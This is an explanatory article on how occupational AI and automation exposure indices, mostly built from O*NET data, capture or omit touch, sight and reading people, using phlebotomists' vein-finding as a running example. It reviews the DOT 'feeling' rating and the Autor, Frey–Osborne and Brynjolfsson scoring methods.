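# How occupational automation indices score sensory and tactile work

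## What an exposure index is and how a job becomes a number

Automation and AI exposure indices are scores that estimate how much of the work in each occupation machines could do. Researchers began publishing them in the 2010s, at first for computers and robots in general and more recently for AI systems that produce text. Governments use them to judge which occupations may change and where to spend money on retraining. An index reduces each occupation to one figure, so a reader needs to know which parts of the work that figure includes. Work that depends on the senses, skilled hands or reading other people is hard to score because written job descriptions tend to leave much of it out.

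A nurse drawing blood does all of these within a few minutes. Before inserting the needle, the nurse looks for a vein in the patient's arm and often feels for one too. *Do Tapping and Massaging during Tourniquet Application Promote Dilation*, a pilot study of ways to make veins swell, describes how staff palpate veins to check their course before choosing one thick enough for a drip. Touch also gives staff a sense of a vessel's diameter and depth, according to *Simulator-Based Metrics for Quantifying Vascular Palpation Skill for Cannulation*, a study of needle insertion for dialysis.

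How much touch adds to sight is less clear. In *Vein depth and diameter as predictive indicators of visibility and palpability* (Matsumoto, Tateishi and colleagues, 2025), three experienced nurses examined the arms of 96 healthy volunteers, most of them women of about 20, without a tourniquet. The nurses could see 85 of the 96 veins and feel only 25, all of which they could also see. The study left out older and chronically ill patients, whose veins are harder to find, so its results don't establish how much touch helps when a nurse can't see the vein.

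The patient may also be frightened. The steps for drawing blood in the World Health Organization's *Best practice in phlebotomy and blood collection* (2010) tell staff to ask about phobias and past fainting, reassure anxious patients and ask what would make them more comfortable. Marked fear is uncommon. *Factors associated with documented distress during venipuncture in routine health checkups* (Yuan, Yen and colleagues, 2026) found that nurses at a hospital in Taiwan had noted distress in 162 of 15,932 adults, about 1 percent. The nurses relied on routine observation (agitation, hesitation, pallor, sweating) without a validated scale, so quieter fear probably went unrecorded.

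Very little of this reaches an index. Most index builders use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Its public website, O*NET OnLine, lists 27 one-sentence task statements for registered nurses. None covers drawing blood, feeling for a vein or calming a patient. Emotional support appears only as part of a broad activity called "Assisting and Caring for Others", and the entry lists social perceptiveness, meaning awareness of how others react and why, as a skill. The entry for phlebotomists, who draw blood for a living, includes "Draw blood from veins" among the most important tasks. That statement then lists equipment (vacuum tube, syringe, butterfly needle) but leaves out how the phlebotomist finds the vein.

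### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Nearly every index rests on what economists call the task approach, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A new machine rarely takes over a whole job. It takes over some tasks, speeds up others and leaves the rest alone, and what happens to the worker depends partly on what remains. Economists usually credit the approach to a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief from the ILO, the UN's labour agency, describes the same idea as the starting point for most exposure estimates. A nurse's tasks include recording vital signs, giving medication, supervising junior staff and, in many hospitals, drawing blood. Software that writes up patient notes changes one task in the bundle but doesn't change how blood is drawn.

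Applying this to a whole economy requires a list of tasks for every job, which researchers get from an occupational database. These databases describe each occupation's tasks, required abilities and working conditions. O*NET, the American database, covers more than 900 occupations with roughly 20,000 task statements, and includes ratings of how important each task or ability is to the job. Only a few countries, among them Italy and Germany, regularly update anything comparable, so researchers often apply American descriptions to workers elsewhere. The ILO warns that people with the same job title can do quite different work in different countries. Nurses, for example, draw blood in some hospitals, while other hospitals employ phlebotomists.

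### From a job to a number

The builder of an index starts by defining the technology. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies for the centre that maintains O*NET. Fifteen of them define AI by its capabilities, which can mean a particular kind of model, a list of applications such as speech recognition, or a set of broad domains that includes vision and robotics. The other four define AI by use, based on what people ask chatbots to do. If "AI" means a chatbot, finding a vein by touch will score near zero however well O*NET describes it, but the task could score higher if the definition includes robots.

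Researchers next choose the unit of work to compare with the technology. Eleven of the 19 studies use tasks or similar activities, four use abilities or skills, and four use the text of job advertisements. Some researchers outside these 19 studies instead ask whether a machine could do the whole occupation.

The same procedure is described differently in each unit. As a task, drawing blood is one sentence, and the rater has to imagine the feel of the vein. As a set of abilities, it becomes near vision, arm-hand steadiness and finger dexterity, which score 72, 69 and 56 for phlebotomists on the O*NET website's 0-to-100 importance scale. Steadiness and dexterity concern how the hand moves, and O*NET has no separate rating for what the fingers feel. Social perceptiveness scores 63, but O*NET classes it as a skill, so an index built from abilities alone leaves it out.

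Indices that score broader units of work lose more detail about each job. O*NET groups its task statements under 41 general activities common to all occupations, one of which is "Handling and Moving Objects". If a rater judges that activity once for all occupations, a phlebotomist and a furniture mover get the same score for it, and differ only in how important the activity is rated for each job.

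The next step is to judge how well the technology matches the unit. Researchers have asked AI specialists, recruited members of the public online, compared the wording of tasks with the wording of patents, and prompted language models to do the rating. Each method has weaknesses. Putka and colleagues point out that one person seldom knows both the job and the technology well. For example, an AI researcher may never have felt for a vein, and a phlebotomist may not know what a robot arm can do. Averaging many ratings reduces individual errors, but not errors that all the raters share. The ILO notes that language models work from text, without contact with real workplaces, and may misjudge tasks that depend on the body or on unspoken know-how.

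The last step combines the unit scores into one score for the occupation, usually as a weighted average. If each task *i* in an occupation has a score *s*ᵢ (say, 1 if a machine can do it and 0 if not) and an importance weight *w*ᵢ, the occupation's score is

E = Σ(*w*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ) / Σ*w*ᵢ

For phlebotomists, the formula gives little weight to the work that defines the job. O*NET OnLine lists 17 core tasks for the occupation, with importance scores between 78 and 100 that add up to 1,502. Drawing blood from veins scores 95, or about 6 percent of the total. Matching forms to specimen tubes has the same weight, and throwing away used needles has slightly more. Finger and heel pricks score 84, so the two core tasks that involve puncturing the skin make up 12 percent together. If a machine could do every core task except those two, the formula would return 0.88, even though the clinic would still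 need a person to take blood from every patient.

Economists call a requirement like this a bottleneck because machines cannot meet it, which keeps them from taking over the rest of the job. A weighted average cannot represent a bottleneck because it treats each task as separable from the others. Some researchers weight tasks by how often workers do them or by the hours they take, and some count core tasks double. These choices change the percentages but don't fix the problem. Putka and colleagues point out more generally that adding up scores for separate tasks can miss how tasks depend on one another and the order in which they must happen. Most of the research they reviewed still adds up task scores, partly because the method scales easily to hundreds of occupations.

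### Exposure, automation, augmentation and displacement

Exposure is the degree to which an occupation's work overlaps with what a technology can do. The term doesn't specify whether the technology helps the worker or replaces them. Putka and colleagues call it augmentation when AI assists people with work they already do while those people stay responsible for decisions, and automation when systems act without human approval and in effect replace human labour on the task. A portable vein finder that shows a nurse where to put the needle augments the blood draw, while a robot that found the vein and inserted the needle unaided would automate it. A broad exposure score could count both in the same way.

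Researchers do not all measure the same thing. Putka and colleagues classified 19 studies, of which seven measure exposure in general, seven measure automation and augmentation separately, three measure only automation, one measures only augmentation, and one reuses three earlier indices of different kinds. Two indices can therefore give the same nurse different scores without either being wrong. The ILO complains that policymakers often treat the resulting numbers as interchangeable.

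Displacement, the loss of jobs or hours because machines take over the work, depends on what employers do, which task scores don't measure. A hospital may find a blood-drawing robot more expensive than a phlebotomist, or patients may refuse it. If vein finders made each draw quicker, the hospital might employ fewer phlebotomists, or it might need just as many because doctors order more blood tests. The ILO lists several factors that the scores leave out, including wages, the cost of adoption, regulation and the extra demand that lower costs can create.

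Jobs can also disappear without a machine taking over their tasks. The ILO's example is the typewriter mechanic, whose skill was no longer needed once offices replaced typewriters with computers. An index built on the mechanics' task list would have correctly found little that a machine could do, but it would not have predicted the occupation's decline. Phlebotomists could similarly lose work to a test that needed no blood sample, regardless of whether robots could draw blood.

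For these reasons the ILO advises governments not to forecast job losses from exposure scores. It recommends reading the scores as early warnings that the content of a job may change, alongside data on employment, wages and the adoption of AI. This advice is sound given what the scores leave out, but they may still help predict job losses, and researchers can check this against the losses that later occurred.

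### Two kinds of validity

An exposure score can be judged by two standards that psychologists use when they design tests. Construct validity is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. An index of exposure to AI has it if the occupations with high scores are those whose work AI can do. Predictive validity is whether a score predicts later outcomes, such as which firms adopt a technology or which occupations shrink.

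To test construct validity, researchers can compare indices meant to measure the same thing, since two that rank occupations in opposite orders cannot both be right. They can also test whether machines can handle the sights, textures and faces that the scores refer to. Testing predictive validity requires workplace records of where people use AI and robots, what the machines cost, and how employment changed in the occupations that the indices had flagged as exposed.

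An index can forecast employment correctly even if its scores don't reflect what machines can do. Suppose raters give phlebotomists a low score because they assume that health care is safe from machines, and employment in the occupation then holds up as forecast. If engineers later built a robot that could find veins reliably, the raters' assumption would give them no reason to change the score, and the forecast would start to fail. An index may also reflect correctly what machines can do and still predict job losses badly, because employers find the machines too expensive. Anyone using a score to forecast employment needs to know why it is high or low as well as how accurate its forecasts have been so far.

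Agreement between indices is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them share a source. Of the 19 core studies in the June 2026 review by Putka and colleagues, 16 used O*NET data in some form. The reviewers regard O*NET as the best information available on what jobs involve, although one of the three works for the centre that runs it. Its data come largely from people who do the jobs and pass through long-standing quality checks, whereas job advertisements, the main alternative, are partly marketing and follow no common standard. Researchers who use only O*NET's occupation titles, to sort advertisements, avoid its omissions, but most also use its task statements, abilities or importance ratings. If those leave out the feel of a vein, most of the indices will too, and several may agree about phlebotomists because they all lack the same information.

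## What the databases record about sight, touch and reading people

O*NET scores every occupation on the same fixed set of ratings, and none of them covers finding a vein by touch. A requirement that matches no rating can appear only if a task statement mentions it. The ratings closest to the senses are the 52 abilities, which are lasting human capacities such as near vision or finger dexterity.

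### Twelve sensory abilities, none of them touch

The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), an expert panel's review of O\*NET, reprints the database's full list of abilities in four groups. Twenty-one are cognitive, such as oral comprehension, deductive reasoning and memorization. Ten are psychomotor, which means they involve controlling movement, and nine are physical, such as strength, stamina, flexibility and balance.

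The remaining 12 are sensory. Seven concern sight: near vision, far vision, colour discrimination, night vision, peripheral vision, depth perception and sensitivity to glare. Five concern hearing and speech: hearing sensitivity, auditory attention, sound localization, speech recognition and speech clarity. Speech clarity, the ability to speak so that others understand, isn't a sense. None of the 12 covers touch, taste or smell.

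Even for sight, O*NET's sensory group covers only part of what a worker does. A phlebotomist looking for a vein needs near vision, the ability to see details at close range, and also flexibility of closure, the ability to detect a known pattern hidden in distracting material. O*NET puts flexibility of closure in its cognitive group, along with perceptual speed, the ability to compare objects or patterns quickly. An index that measured perception with the sensory group alone would include the phlebotomist's near vision but omit the ability to recognize the vein.

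O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Abilities* defines the sensory group as abilities of "visual, auditory and speech perception", which excludes touch. Among the definitions of the 52 abilities, the word "touch" appears only in the one for time sharing, the ability to switch between sources of information. Reaction time, for instance, is defined as the speed of response to a signal, and the kinds of signal given are sound, light and picture. This leaves out touch, which a phlebotomist relies on to stop pushing when the resistance on the needle changes.

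The definitions of finger dexterity and manual dexterity describe movement rather than touch. Finger dexterity means making precisely coordinated finger movements to grasp, manipulate or assemble very small objects. Manual dexterity means moving the hands quickly to do the same with objects in general. People usually need touch to move their fingers well, so a high dexterity score is some indirect evidence that a job needs touch. But the score doesn't distinguish a worker who feels for information, such as a nurse checking the course of a vein, from one who places small parts by eye.

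Touch enters O*NET through one question about working conditions. The U.S. Department of Labor sends workers in each occupation a questionnaire about their current job, with one item on how much the job requires using the hands to "handle, control, or feel objects, tools or controls". According to Singulariki's *Spend Time Using Your Hands to Handle, Control, or Feel Objects*, a page on a website that republishes O*NET data, 894 occupations average 3.31 on the item's scale of 1 to 5. Because the item joins three verbs with "or", the average doesn't show which of them the workers had in mind. A bus driver who grips a steering wheel all day, for example, could answer 5 without feeling for anything.

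### Feeling in the older dictionary and the newer survey

O*NET's predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), did record touch, in a rating called "feeling". According to *DOT*, a history of the dictionary by the vocational software company SkillTRAN, the 1977 edition treated reaching, handling, fingering and feeling as one factor. The Labor Department's last revision, in 1991, rated each separately, which helped the Social Security Administration decide disability claims that depended on the use of the hands.

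The separate rating for feeling distinguishes some jobs that the other ratings do not. The U.S. Department of Labor's companion volume, *Selected Characteristics of Occupations Defined in the Revised Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1993), rates each physical demand of an occupation as N (absent), O (occasional), F (frequent, meaning between a third and two thirds of the working day) or C (constant). Inventory clerks and fur-storage clerks both have an F for reaching, handling and fingering. For feeling, the inventory clerk has an N and the fur-storage clerk an F, presumably because that clerk judges furs by touch. Customs officers who open and repack goods also have an F for feeling, while most of the other stock and shipping jobs in the same part of the table have an N.

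Analysts produced these letters by watching people work and interviewing them or their supervisors. They rated the typical job in each occupation, and the department warned that the ratings might not match the work in a particular firm. Critics also complained that analysts' training varied between field offices, so the letters are not precise measurements.

O*NET did not keep the touch rating. The contractors who built its prototype in the mid-1990s adopted a list of abilities that the psychologist Edwin Fleishman and M. E. Reilly had published in 1992. The National Research Council describes the 52 scales as taken "almost verbatim" from that work. Fleishman's scales suit the selection of workers, since an employer can rate how much of an ability a job needs and then test applicants for it. O*NET seems to lack a touch rating because the list had none. Any index that uses O*NET's abilities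 therefore omits touch too, including indices meant for robots that handle objects.

*The Content Model*, a chapter of the same National Research Council review (2010), summarizes the physical demands in the 1991 dictionary without mentioning that analysts had rated feeling. It gives only a combined entry for reaching and handling.

The Social Security Administration still needed to know which jobs require feeling in the fingers. A person with nerve damage may move their fingers normally but feel little with them, and the agency has to decide which jobs that person can still do. In 1999 it told its claims officials not to use O*NET, and it kept using the older Dictionary of Occupational Titles. In December 2008 it set up an advisory panel to plan a replacement for the dictionary.

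The Social Security Administration's *Report of the Physical Demands Subcommittee* (2009) lists the sensory demands as feeling, vision, hearing, and taste and smell. It defines feeling as perceiving qualities such as size, shape and temperature through the skin. The panel's subcommittee recommended that the agency consider finer and more functional measures of feeling, vision and hearing. It wanted taste and smell included because some occupations, such as chef and firefighter, depend on them.

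None of the subcommittee's members specialized in sensory demands, and its literature search found little recent research on them. It therefore proposed a roundtable of outside experts, but only on vision and hearing. It defined touch, which had the least research behind it in the occupational databases, but did not study it further.

The Occupational Requirements Survey (ORS), which the agency eventually commissioned, again left out feeling by touch. The Bureau of Labor Statistics agreed in 2012 to develop the survey and began collecting data in 2015. Its *ORS Collection Guide* (2013), which field staff used during testing, includes questions about reaching, gross manipulation and fine manipulation, and describes them all as questions about motor skills.

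A later definition from the Bureau of Labor Statistics mentions touch only as a form of finger work, describing fine manipulation as "picking, pinching, touching or otherwise working primarily with fingers". The bureau's examples include a dental hygienist scraping tartar off teeth and a bartender tapping orders into a touch screen. In 2023, 98.8 percent of civilian workers had jobs that required fine manipulation, so jobs differ more in how much time workers spend on it. About 77 percent of barbers do it for between a third and two thirds of the day, while 40 percent of computer programmers do it for no more than 2 percent of the day. These figures don't measure how much workers learn by touch.

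| Work content | DOT (1991 revision) | O*NET abilities | Occupational Requirements Survey (2013 test questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | Near and far vision, depth, focusing, colour, field of vision | Seven visual abilities | Near, far and peripheral vision |
| Hearing | One rating | Four abilities, plus speech clarity | Moderate sounds, loud sounds |
| Touch | "Feeling" | None | None |
| Hand movement | Reaching, handling, fingering | Arm-hand steadiness, manual dexterity, finger dexterity and others | Reaching, gross and fine manipulation |
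| Taste and smell | One joint rating | None | None |

### Reading other people

Unlike touch, reading other people has its own rating in O*NET, called social perceptiveness. It is one of 35 skills, which O*NET analysts rate separately from abilities. O*NET groups it under social skills with coordination, persuasion, negotiation, instruction and service orientation. An index built from abilities alone therefore leaves out how well a nurse must notice fear, though it reflects how well the nurse must see in the dark.

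A few abilities are relevant to dealing with people. Oral comprehension and speech recognition concern understanding what someone says. Problem sensitivity, the ability to tell that something is wrong or likely to go wrong, could cover noticing that a patient is about to faint, although its definition doesn't mention people. If a patient says "I'm fine" while turning pale, the first two abilities cover hearing and understanding the words, and near vision covers seeing the change of colour. Concluding from both that the patient is frightened is social perceptiveness.

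O*NET also covers this work in its work styles, which describe personality and include concern for others, and in its list of general activities, which includes resolving conflicts and caring for people. These ratings describe a worker's disposition or the kind of contact the job involves, not what the worker has to perceive. Social perceptiveness is a single number for every interpersonal cue, so it can't show whether an occupation depends on faces, tone of voice or long acquaintance with the same person. A telephone counsellor and a ward nurse might get the same score, though the machines that could replace them would need quite different abilities.

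### How analysts make the ratings

Trained analysts rate abilities and skills, while workers answer questions about their tasks, activities and working conditions. Burgoyne and Reeder (2025) explain in *O\*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities* that workers know their daily duties best, but analysts better understand the definitions of abilities and skills, and some workers might inflate their answers in the hope of influencing pay or training.

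Eight analysts read written information about an occupation, and each rates all 52 abilities for importance, on a scale from 1 to 5, and for level, on a scale from 0 to 7. If six or more give an ability the lowest importance rating, O*NET marks its level as not relevant to the occupation. In the 2025 round, which covered 78 occupations, O*NET marked the level of night vision as not relevant in 50, manual dexterity in 17, finger dexterity in four and near vision in none.

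One line of the published results shows what the procedure yields. For food service managers, the O*NET table of ratings gives finger dexterity a mean importance of 2.88, a standard deviation of 0.35 and a standard error of 0.13. The standard deviation measures the spread of the eight ratings. With whole-number ratings and so little spread, seven analysts must have chosen 3 and one must have chosen 2. The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary if other analysts had done the rating, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters:

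0.354 / √8 ≈ 0.125

The mean is 2.88 and its standard error is rounded to 0.13 in the table, which gives a 95 percent range (1.96 standard errors either side) of roughly 2.6 to 3.1. On the O*NET website's 0-to-100 scale, the mean is 47, compared with 56 for phlebotomists.

O*NET uses the same arithmetic to decide when to withhold a rating. When the standard error exceeds 0.51, the 95 percent range reaches more than a full point either side of the mean, and O*NET flags the figure as too uncertain. The speech clarity rating for fundraising managers exceeded this limit in 2025, with a mean level of 3.88, a standard deviation of 1.46 and a standard error of 0.52. Burgoyne and Reeder counted only 11 flags among 4,056 level ratings, and no importance rating has exceeded the limit since the third round.

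They also measured how consistently the analysts rank occupations on each ability, using a coefficient that would be 1 if they agreed perfectly. For ratings of importance, it was 0.97 for manual dexterity, 0.95 for finger dexterity and 0.75 for near vision, the second-lowest of all 52 abilities. The figure for near vision is probably low because almost every occupation needs it, which leaves few real differences for the analysts to agree on. In an index, the dexterity ratings therefore separate occupations more sharply than the near vision rating does.

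The high agreement should be discounted somewhat, because analysts who rate an occupation again can see its earlier average ratings. Burgoyne and Reeder themselves suggest that agreement dips in rounds with many new occupations because those have no earlier ratings to consult. The analysts also start from the same written description. The Social Security Administration told the National Research Council that one of its objections to O*NET was that analysts judged physical requirements on paper instead of watching people work. Eight analysts can agree on how much finger dexterity phlebotomists need without knowing that phlebotomists find veins by feel.

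The advisers to Social Security rejected workers' own reports of physical demands as neither reliable nor valid. They believed that all of O*NET's data came from such reports, but its data on abilities does not. Their objection does apply to the question about handling, controlling or feeling objects, which workers answer themselves.

### Averages, anchors and old data

Even a good O*NET rating is an average across the jobs in an occupation. The old Dictionary of Occupational Titles had more than 12,000 titles, while O*NET had 1,102 occupations by 2009. Sylvia Karman of the Social Security Administration showed the National Research Council a chart of 553 old titles that, by her account, O*NET had combined into one occupation, production workers' helpers, despite wide differences in their physical requirements. The Council answered that O*NET's occupations were never meant to be simple sums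 of old titles, and called for research on how much the jobs within them vary. If a fur-storage clerk and an inventory clerk are in the same occupation, a single rating for feeling would describe neither of them.

The level scales have a different weakness. Each uses a few example tasks as anchors. For arm-hand steadiness, according to the Council's 2010 review, lighting a candle is the anchor at 2, threading a needle at 4 and cutting facets on a diamond at 6. A score of 3 falls between lighting a candle and threading a needle, with no example of its own. It is also unclear whether a score describes the hardest thing the worker ever does or an ordinary day's work, which makes it difficult to compare a machine with the score. For example, a robot that can handle a typical blood draw may fail on the patient whose veins are hardest to find.

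*The O*NET content model* makes similar complaints about the database. The paper calls O*NET's scope and sampling impressive, but finds that its content has significant gaps and duplication and that its questions are often vague or too complex.

Updates are also slow. The ten most recent rounds of ability ratings covered 965 occupations, counting some more than once, so a full pass through the list of more than 900 takes about a decade. In its *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), a request for permission to continue collecting data, the U.S. Department of Labor proposed to keep updating occupations "that reflect older data", subject to its yearly budget. Old ratings are a serious problem for tasks that software has changed, but less so for touch. Phlebotomists need their fingertips about as much as they did ten years ago, and a new round of ratings would still not measure touch.

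### What O*NET was built for

Much of this criticism is unfair to O*NET, because its builders were not trying to predict automation. The U.S. Department of Labor's *ONET Supporting Statement* (2015) gives the aim as a common language that all audiences can use to describe occupations. The advisory panel that proposed the system in 1993 wanted ordinary people to be able to judge whether they could do a job, and considered identifying transferable skills the system's most important function. A short list of abilities that applies to every occupation works well for a job seeker comparing careers.

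That purpose may also help explain why nobody insisted on a rating for touch. Employers and career counsellors care about abilities in which people differ. Most applicants for a job in a clinic can learn to feel a vein, so a rating for touch would seldom help anyone choose between a clinic and an office. Forecasting automation instead requires knowing what almost all people can do and machines cannot, because those abilities may keep people in their jobs even if no employer tests for them.

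The defence has limits, because most applicants can also see at close range and follow speech, yet O*NET rates both for every occupation. The Labor Department had published a rating for feeling only a few years before it built O*NET. The National Research Council warned that if the database leaves out important features of occupations, every application built on it suffers.

*The O*NET content model* reports that O*NET's ratings have generally sensible correlations with wages, so the ratings do capture something real about jobs. But wages are a poor check on whether a database omits touch, because employers have little reason to pay extra for an ability that nearly every applicant has. A database could leave touch out and still match the pattern of pay almost as well.

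## Scores from expert judgement

O*NET rates how much finger dexterity each occupation requires, but not whether a machine could do the work. Researchers have to judge that themselves, and they have disagreed. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated finger dexterity as a sign that machines would take over a job, while Frey and Osborne (2013) listed it among the obstacles to automation.

### Nimble fingers as a sign of routine work

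Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, wanted to explain why the spread of computers had coincided with rising demand for graduates. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following rules written by a programmer. They classed sorting and repetitive assembly as routine manual work, but truck driving and cleaning buildings as nonroutine, because nobody could then write out rules for how a driver uses their eyes and limbs in traffic.

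Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) measured two kinds of manual work with ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. For routine manual work they used finger dexterity, which the dictionary's analysts defined as the ability to move the fingers, and manipulate small objects with them, rapidly or accurately. The Labor Department's example tasks included sewing trimmings onto articles, packing fruit and attaching hands to the faces of watches. For nonroutine manual work they used eye-hand-foot coordination, with examples such as tending cattle, driving a bus, pruning trees and performing gymnastics.

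The Labor Department's analysts hadn't rated how easily machines could replace either ability. Autor and his co-authors judged this themselves from the definitions, the example tasks and the average ratings of occupations in 1970. Finger dexterity probably served as a marker because many jobs that called for quick fingers also repeated the same movement all day. Repetition made those jobs easy to mechanize, though the fingers themselves may have been hard to imitate. A machine built to make one movement could replace a worker who attached watch hands, without needing a robot hand.

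The economists also counted some perception as routine. To check their results, they built broader measures that each combined several ratings. Their measure of routine manual work added manual dexterity, motor coordination and shape perception to finger dexterity, and their measure of routine mental work included telling colours apart.

The employment data partly fit their view of handwork. They scored each job by its percentile in the 1960 distribution of each rating, so the average job that year scored 50. Between 1970 and 1998, as employment moved between occupations, the average for finger dexterity fell by 4.3 points. But the average for eye-hand-foot coordination, which computers were not expected to affect, fell by 4.9 points, so a falling average is weak evidence that computers caused the decline.

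Comparing industries gives a better test. Using finger dexterity alone, the economists found that industries that adopted computers faster cut this work clearly faster only in the 1990s. In the 1970s and 1980s, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. The broader measure of handwork gave a clear link in all three decades. Within occupations, however, they found no reliable relation between computer use and changes in the finger dexterity rating from 1977 to 1991. Computers seem to have gone along with fewer people doing handwork, while the remaining jobs needed about as much dexterity as before.

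### The same ability as a bottleneck

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne started from the same economic model but changed its assumption about machines. They argued that programmers no longer had to write out every rule because software could learn patterns from large collections of data. Machines could therefore take over almost any task that didn't run into an engineering bottleneck. They used research papers and a workshop at Oxford's engineering department to identify bottlenecks in perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

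Frey and Osborne's account of perception and manipulation covers much of what O*NET leaves out. They wrote that robots had trouble recognizing objects in a cluttered space, handling irregular ones, and noticing and correcting mistakes such as dropping something. Engineers also struggled to build robot hands that were soft, gave way under pressure and supplied useful tactile feedback. Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that anyone would fully solve these problems in the next decade or two.

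To score occupations, Frey and Osborne first labelled by hand the 70 they felt surest about. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each occupation's O*NET tasks and asked whether the best available computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. The 37 that got a 1 include sewing machine operators, assemblers of electronic equipment and taxi drivers. The 33 that got a 0 include doctors, dentists, nurses, hairdressers and plumbers.

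They then picked nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks, and used the level ratings where O*NET had them. The table shows each variable's average for occupations that ended up at low, medium and high risk.

| Bottleneck | O*NET variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
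| | Cramped work space, awkward positions | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

None of the three variables in the perception and manipulation group measures perception. Two concern hand movement, and the third measures how often workers have to squeeze into awkward positions. O*NET had ratings for near vision, depth perception and hearing, but Frey and Osborne used none of them. It had no rating for touch that they could have used, so their scores could not reflect the problem of tactile feedback, which they had described in their paper.

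Leaving out sight matters most for jobs that consist largely of looking. Inspectors, testers and sorters scored 0.98, near the top of the ranking. This fits Frey and Osborne's expectation, elsewhere in their argument, that cheap sensors and pattern-recognition software would replace workers who look for defects in equipment or watch security cameras. But the score can't reflect how hard the visual work is. If one inspector checks identical bottles on a conveyor and another searches irregular castings for cracks, their scores would differ only through their ratings for dexterity, posture, creativity and social skills.

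The last step extended the 70 labels to 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that gives similar answers to occupations with similar ratings. From the nine ratings, it estimates a number *f* for each occupation and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

When *f* is 0, the probability is 0.5, and the method's estimates move towards that value for occupations unlike any of the labelled ones. Registered nurses scored 0.009, an *f* of about −4.7. Massage therapists scored 0.54, an *f* of about 0.2. That score is close to the method's default of 0.5, so it shouldn't count as a finding that massage is moderately easy to automate. Phlebotomists have no entry of their own.

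Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labels and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. It averaged 0.894 on a measure that equals 1 for perfect sorting and 0.5 for guessing. A simpler linear model scored 0.827. They correctly concluded that their judgements were consistently related to the O*NET variables. But the test can't show that the judgements were right about machines, because the same people assigned both halves of the labels.

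Frey and Osborne used the classifier's probabilities even where they contradicted their own labels. They had labelled waiters as safe from automation, but the final probability was 0.94. They had labelled surveyors as automatable, but the final probability was 0.38. They describe the O*NET variables as objective, and therefore able to correct mistakes in the labels. That is too generous for dexterity, since the ability ratings are themselves the judgements of a few analysts.

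Occupations with a probability above 0.7 were classed as high risk and made up 47 percent of US employment in 2010, or about 65 million of the 138 million jobs covered. Another 19 percent of jobs were at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. The 47 percent includes everyone in a high-risk occupation, even workers whose own jobs contain tasks that machines can't do. Frey and Osborne stated that they had not estimated how many jobs would disappear, and that they had ignored wages, regulation and public resistance.

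### High dexterity, high risk

The low-risk occupations in these scores need the least dexterity, though they should need the most if dexterity protected jobs. Finger dexterity averages 36 in low-risk occupations and 40 in high-risk ones, and manual dexterity averages 22 and 36. Social perceptiveness is higher in low-risk occupations, as the theory predicts, at 51 compared with 37 in high-risk ones.

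Frey and Osborne interpret the pattern as two waves of automation with a pause between them. They attribute the medium risk of repair and maintenance jobs to the need for better robot hands and perception, and cite the medium-risk group's high dexterity averages as evidence. But the high-risk group's dexterity averages are slightly higher, and only the average for cramped work space is highest in the medium-risk group.

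The training labels are a simpler explanation for the scores. Sewing machine operators and electronics assemblers, who work mostly with their fingers, were labelled 1 (automatable). Dentists and doctors also need skilled hands, but they were labelled 0 (not automatable), and they have high social ratings too. A classifier trained on such examples will probably rely little on dexterity and heavily on social ratings. In the final ranking, hand sewers and watch repairers score 0.99, engravers 0.98 and dental laboratory technicians 0.97, while physicians and surgeons score 0.004.

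The two studies differ more in theory than in their numbers. Frey and Osborne called dexterity a bottleneck to automation, but their probabilities rank jobs that rely on finger dexterity much as Autor and colleagues would have expected. *Automation and the changing nature of work* (2022) reached a similar result using European labour force data and a different classification of which jobs can be automated. It found that jobs that involve making objects are the most likely to be automated, unless they also involve abstract thinking or dealing with people. On this evidence, handwork lowers a nurse's risk score very little, and most of the reduction comes from contact with patients.

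Machines might also make finger skills more productive instead of replacing them. In *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016*, Cavounidis, Dicandia and colleagues estimated how the productivity of different skills changed by tracking workers' moves between occupations. They found that productivity grew rapidly for finger dexterity and routine mental skill, and slowly for abstract and social skills. An electric typewriter, for instance, still needs a typist's fingers but lets the typist produce more pages. The effect on typists' jobs would then depend on how much more typing employers wanted.

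### Suitability for machine learning

*What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) covers a narrower technology, machine learning, which is software that improves at a task through experience. To score which work suits it, the researchers wrote a rubric of 23 statements about a task and had people rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale. The raters judged 2,069 work activities that O*NET shares across occupations, and the researchers combined the ratings into scores for tasks and then for whole jobs.

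Experts wrote the questions, but non-experts gave most of the answers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors recruited raters through CrowdFlower, an online platform for small paid tasks. According to slides titled *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, ten raters scored each activity.

The rubric treats heavy physical activity as an obstacle to machine learning and favours tasks whose inputs and outputs can be measured well enough for software to learn the connection between them. The second criterion works against touch regardless of how dexterous robots are. For example, clinics record which tube a blood sample went into but not what the phlebotomist's fingertip felt before the needle went in, so software has little to learn from.

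Massage therapists had the lowest score, 2.78. Animal scientists were next at 3.09, followed by archaeologists, public address announcers, and plasterers and stucco masons at 3.14. In MIT Better World's *Reinventing Jobs*, Brynjolfsson attributes the low scores of massage therapy and archaeology to the manual dexterity they need, and says people have an advantage over machines in connecting with other people.

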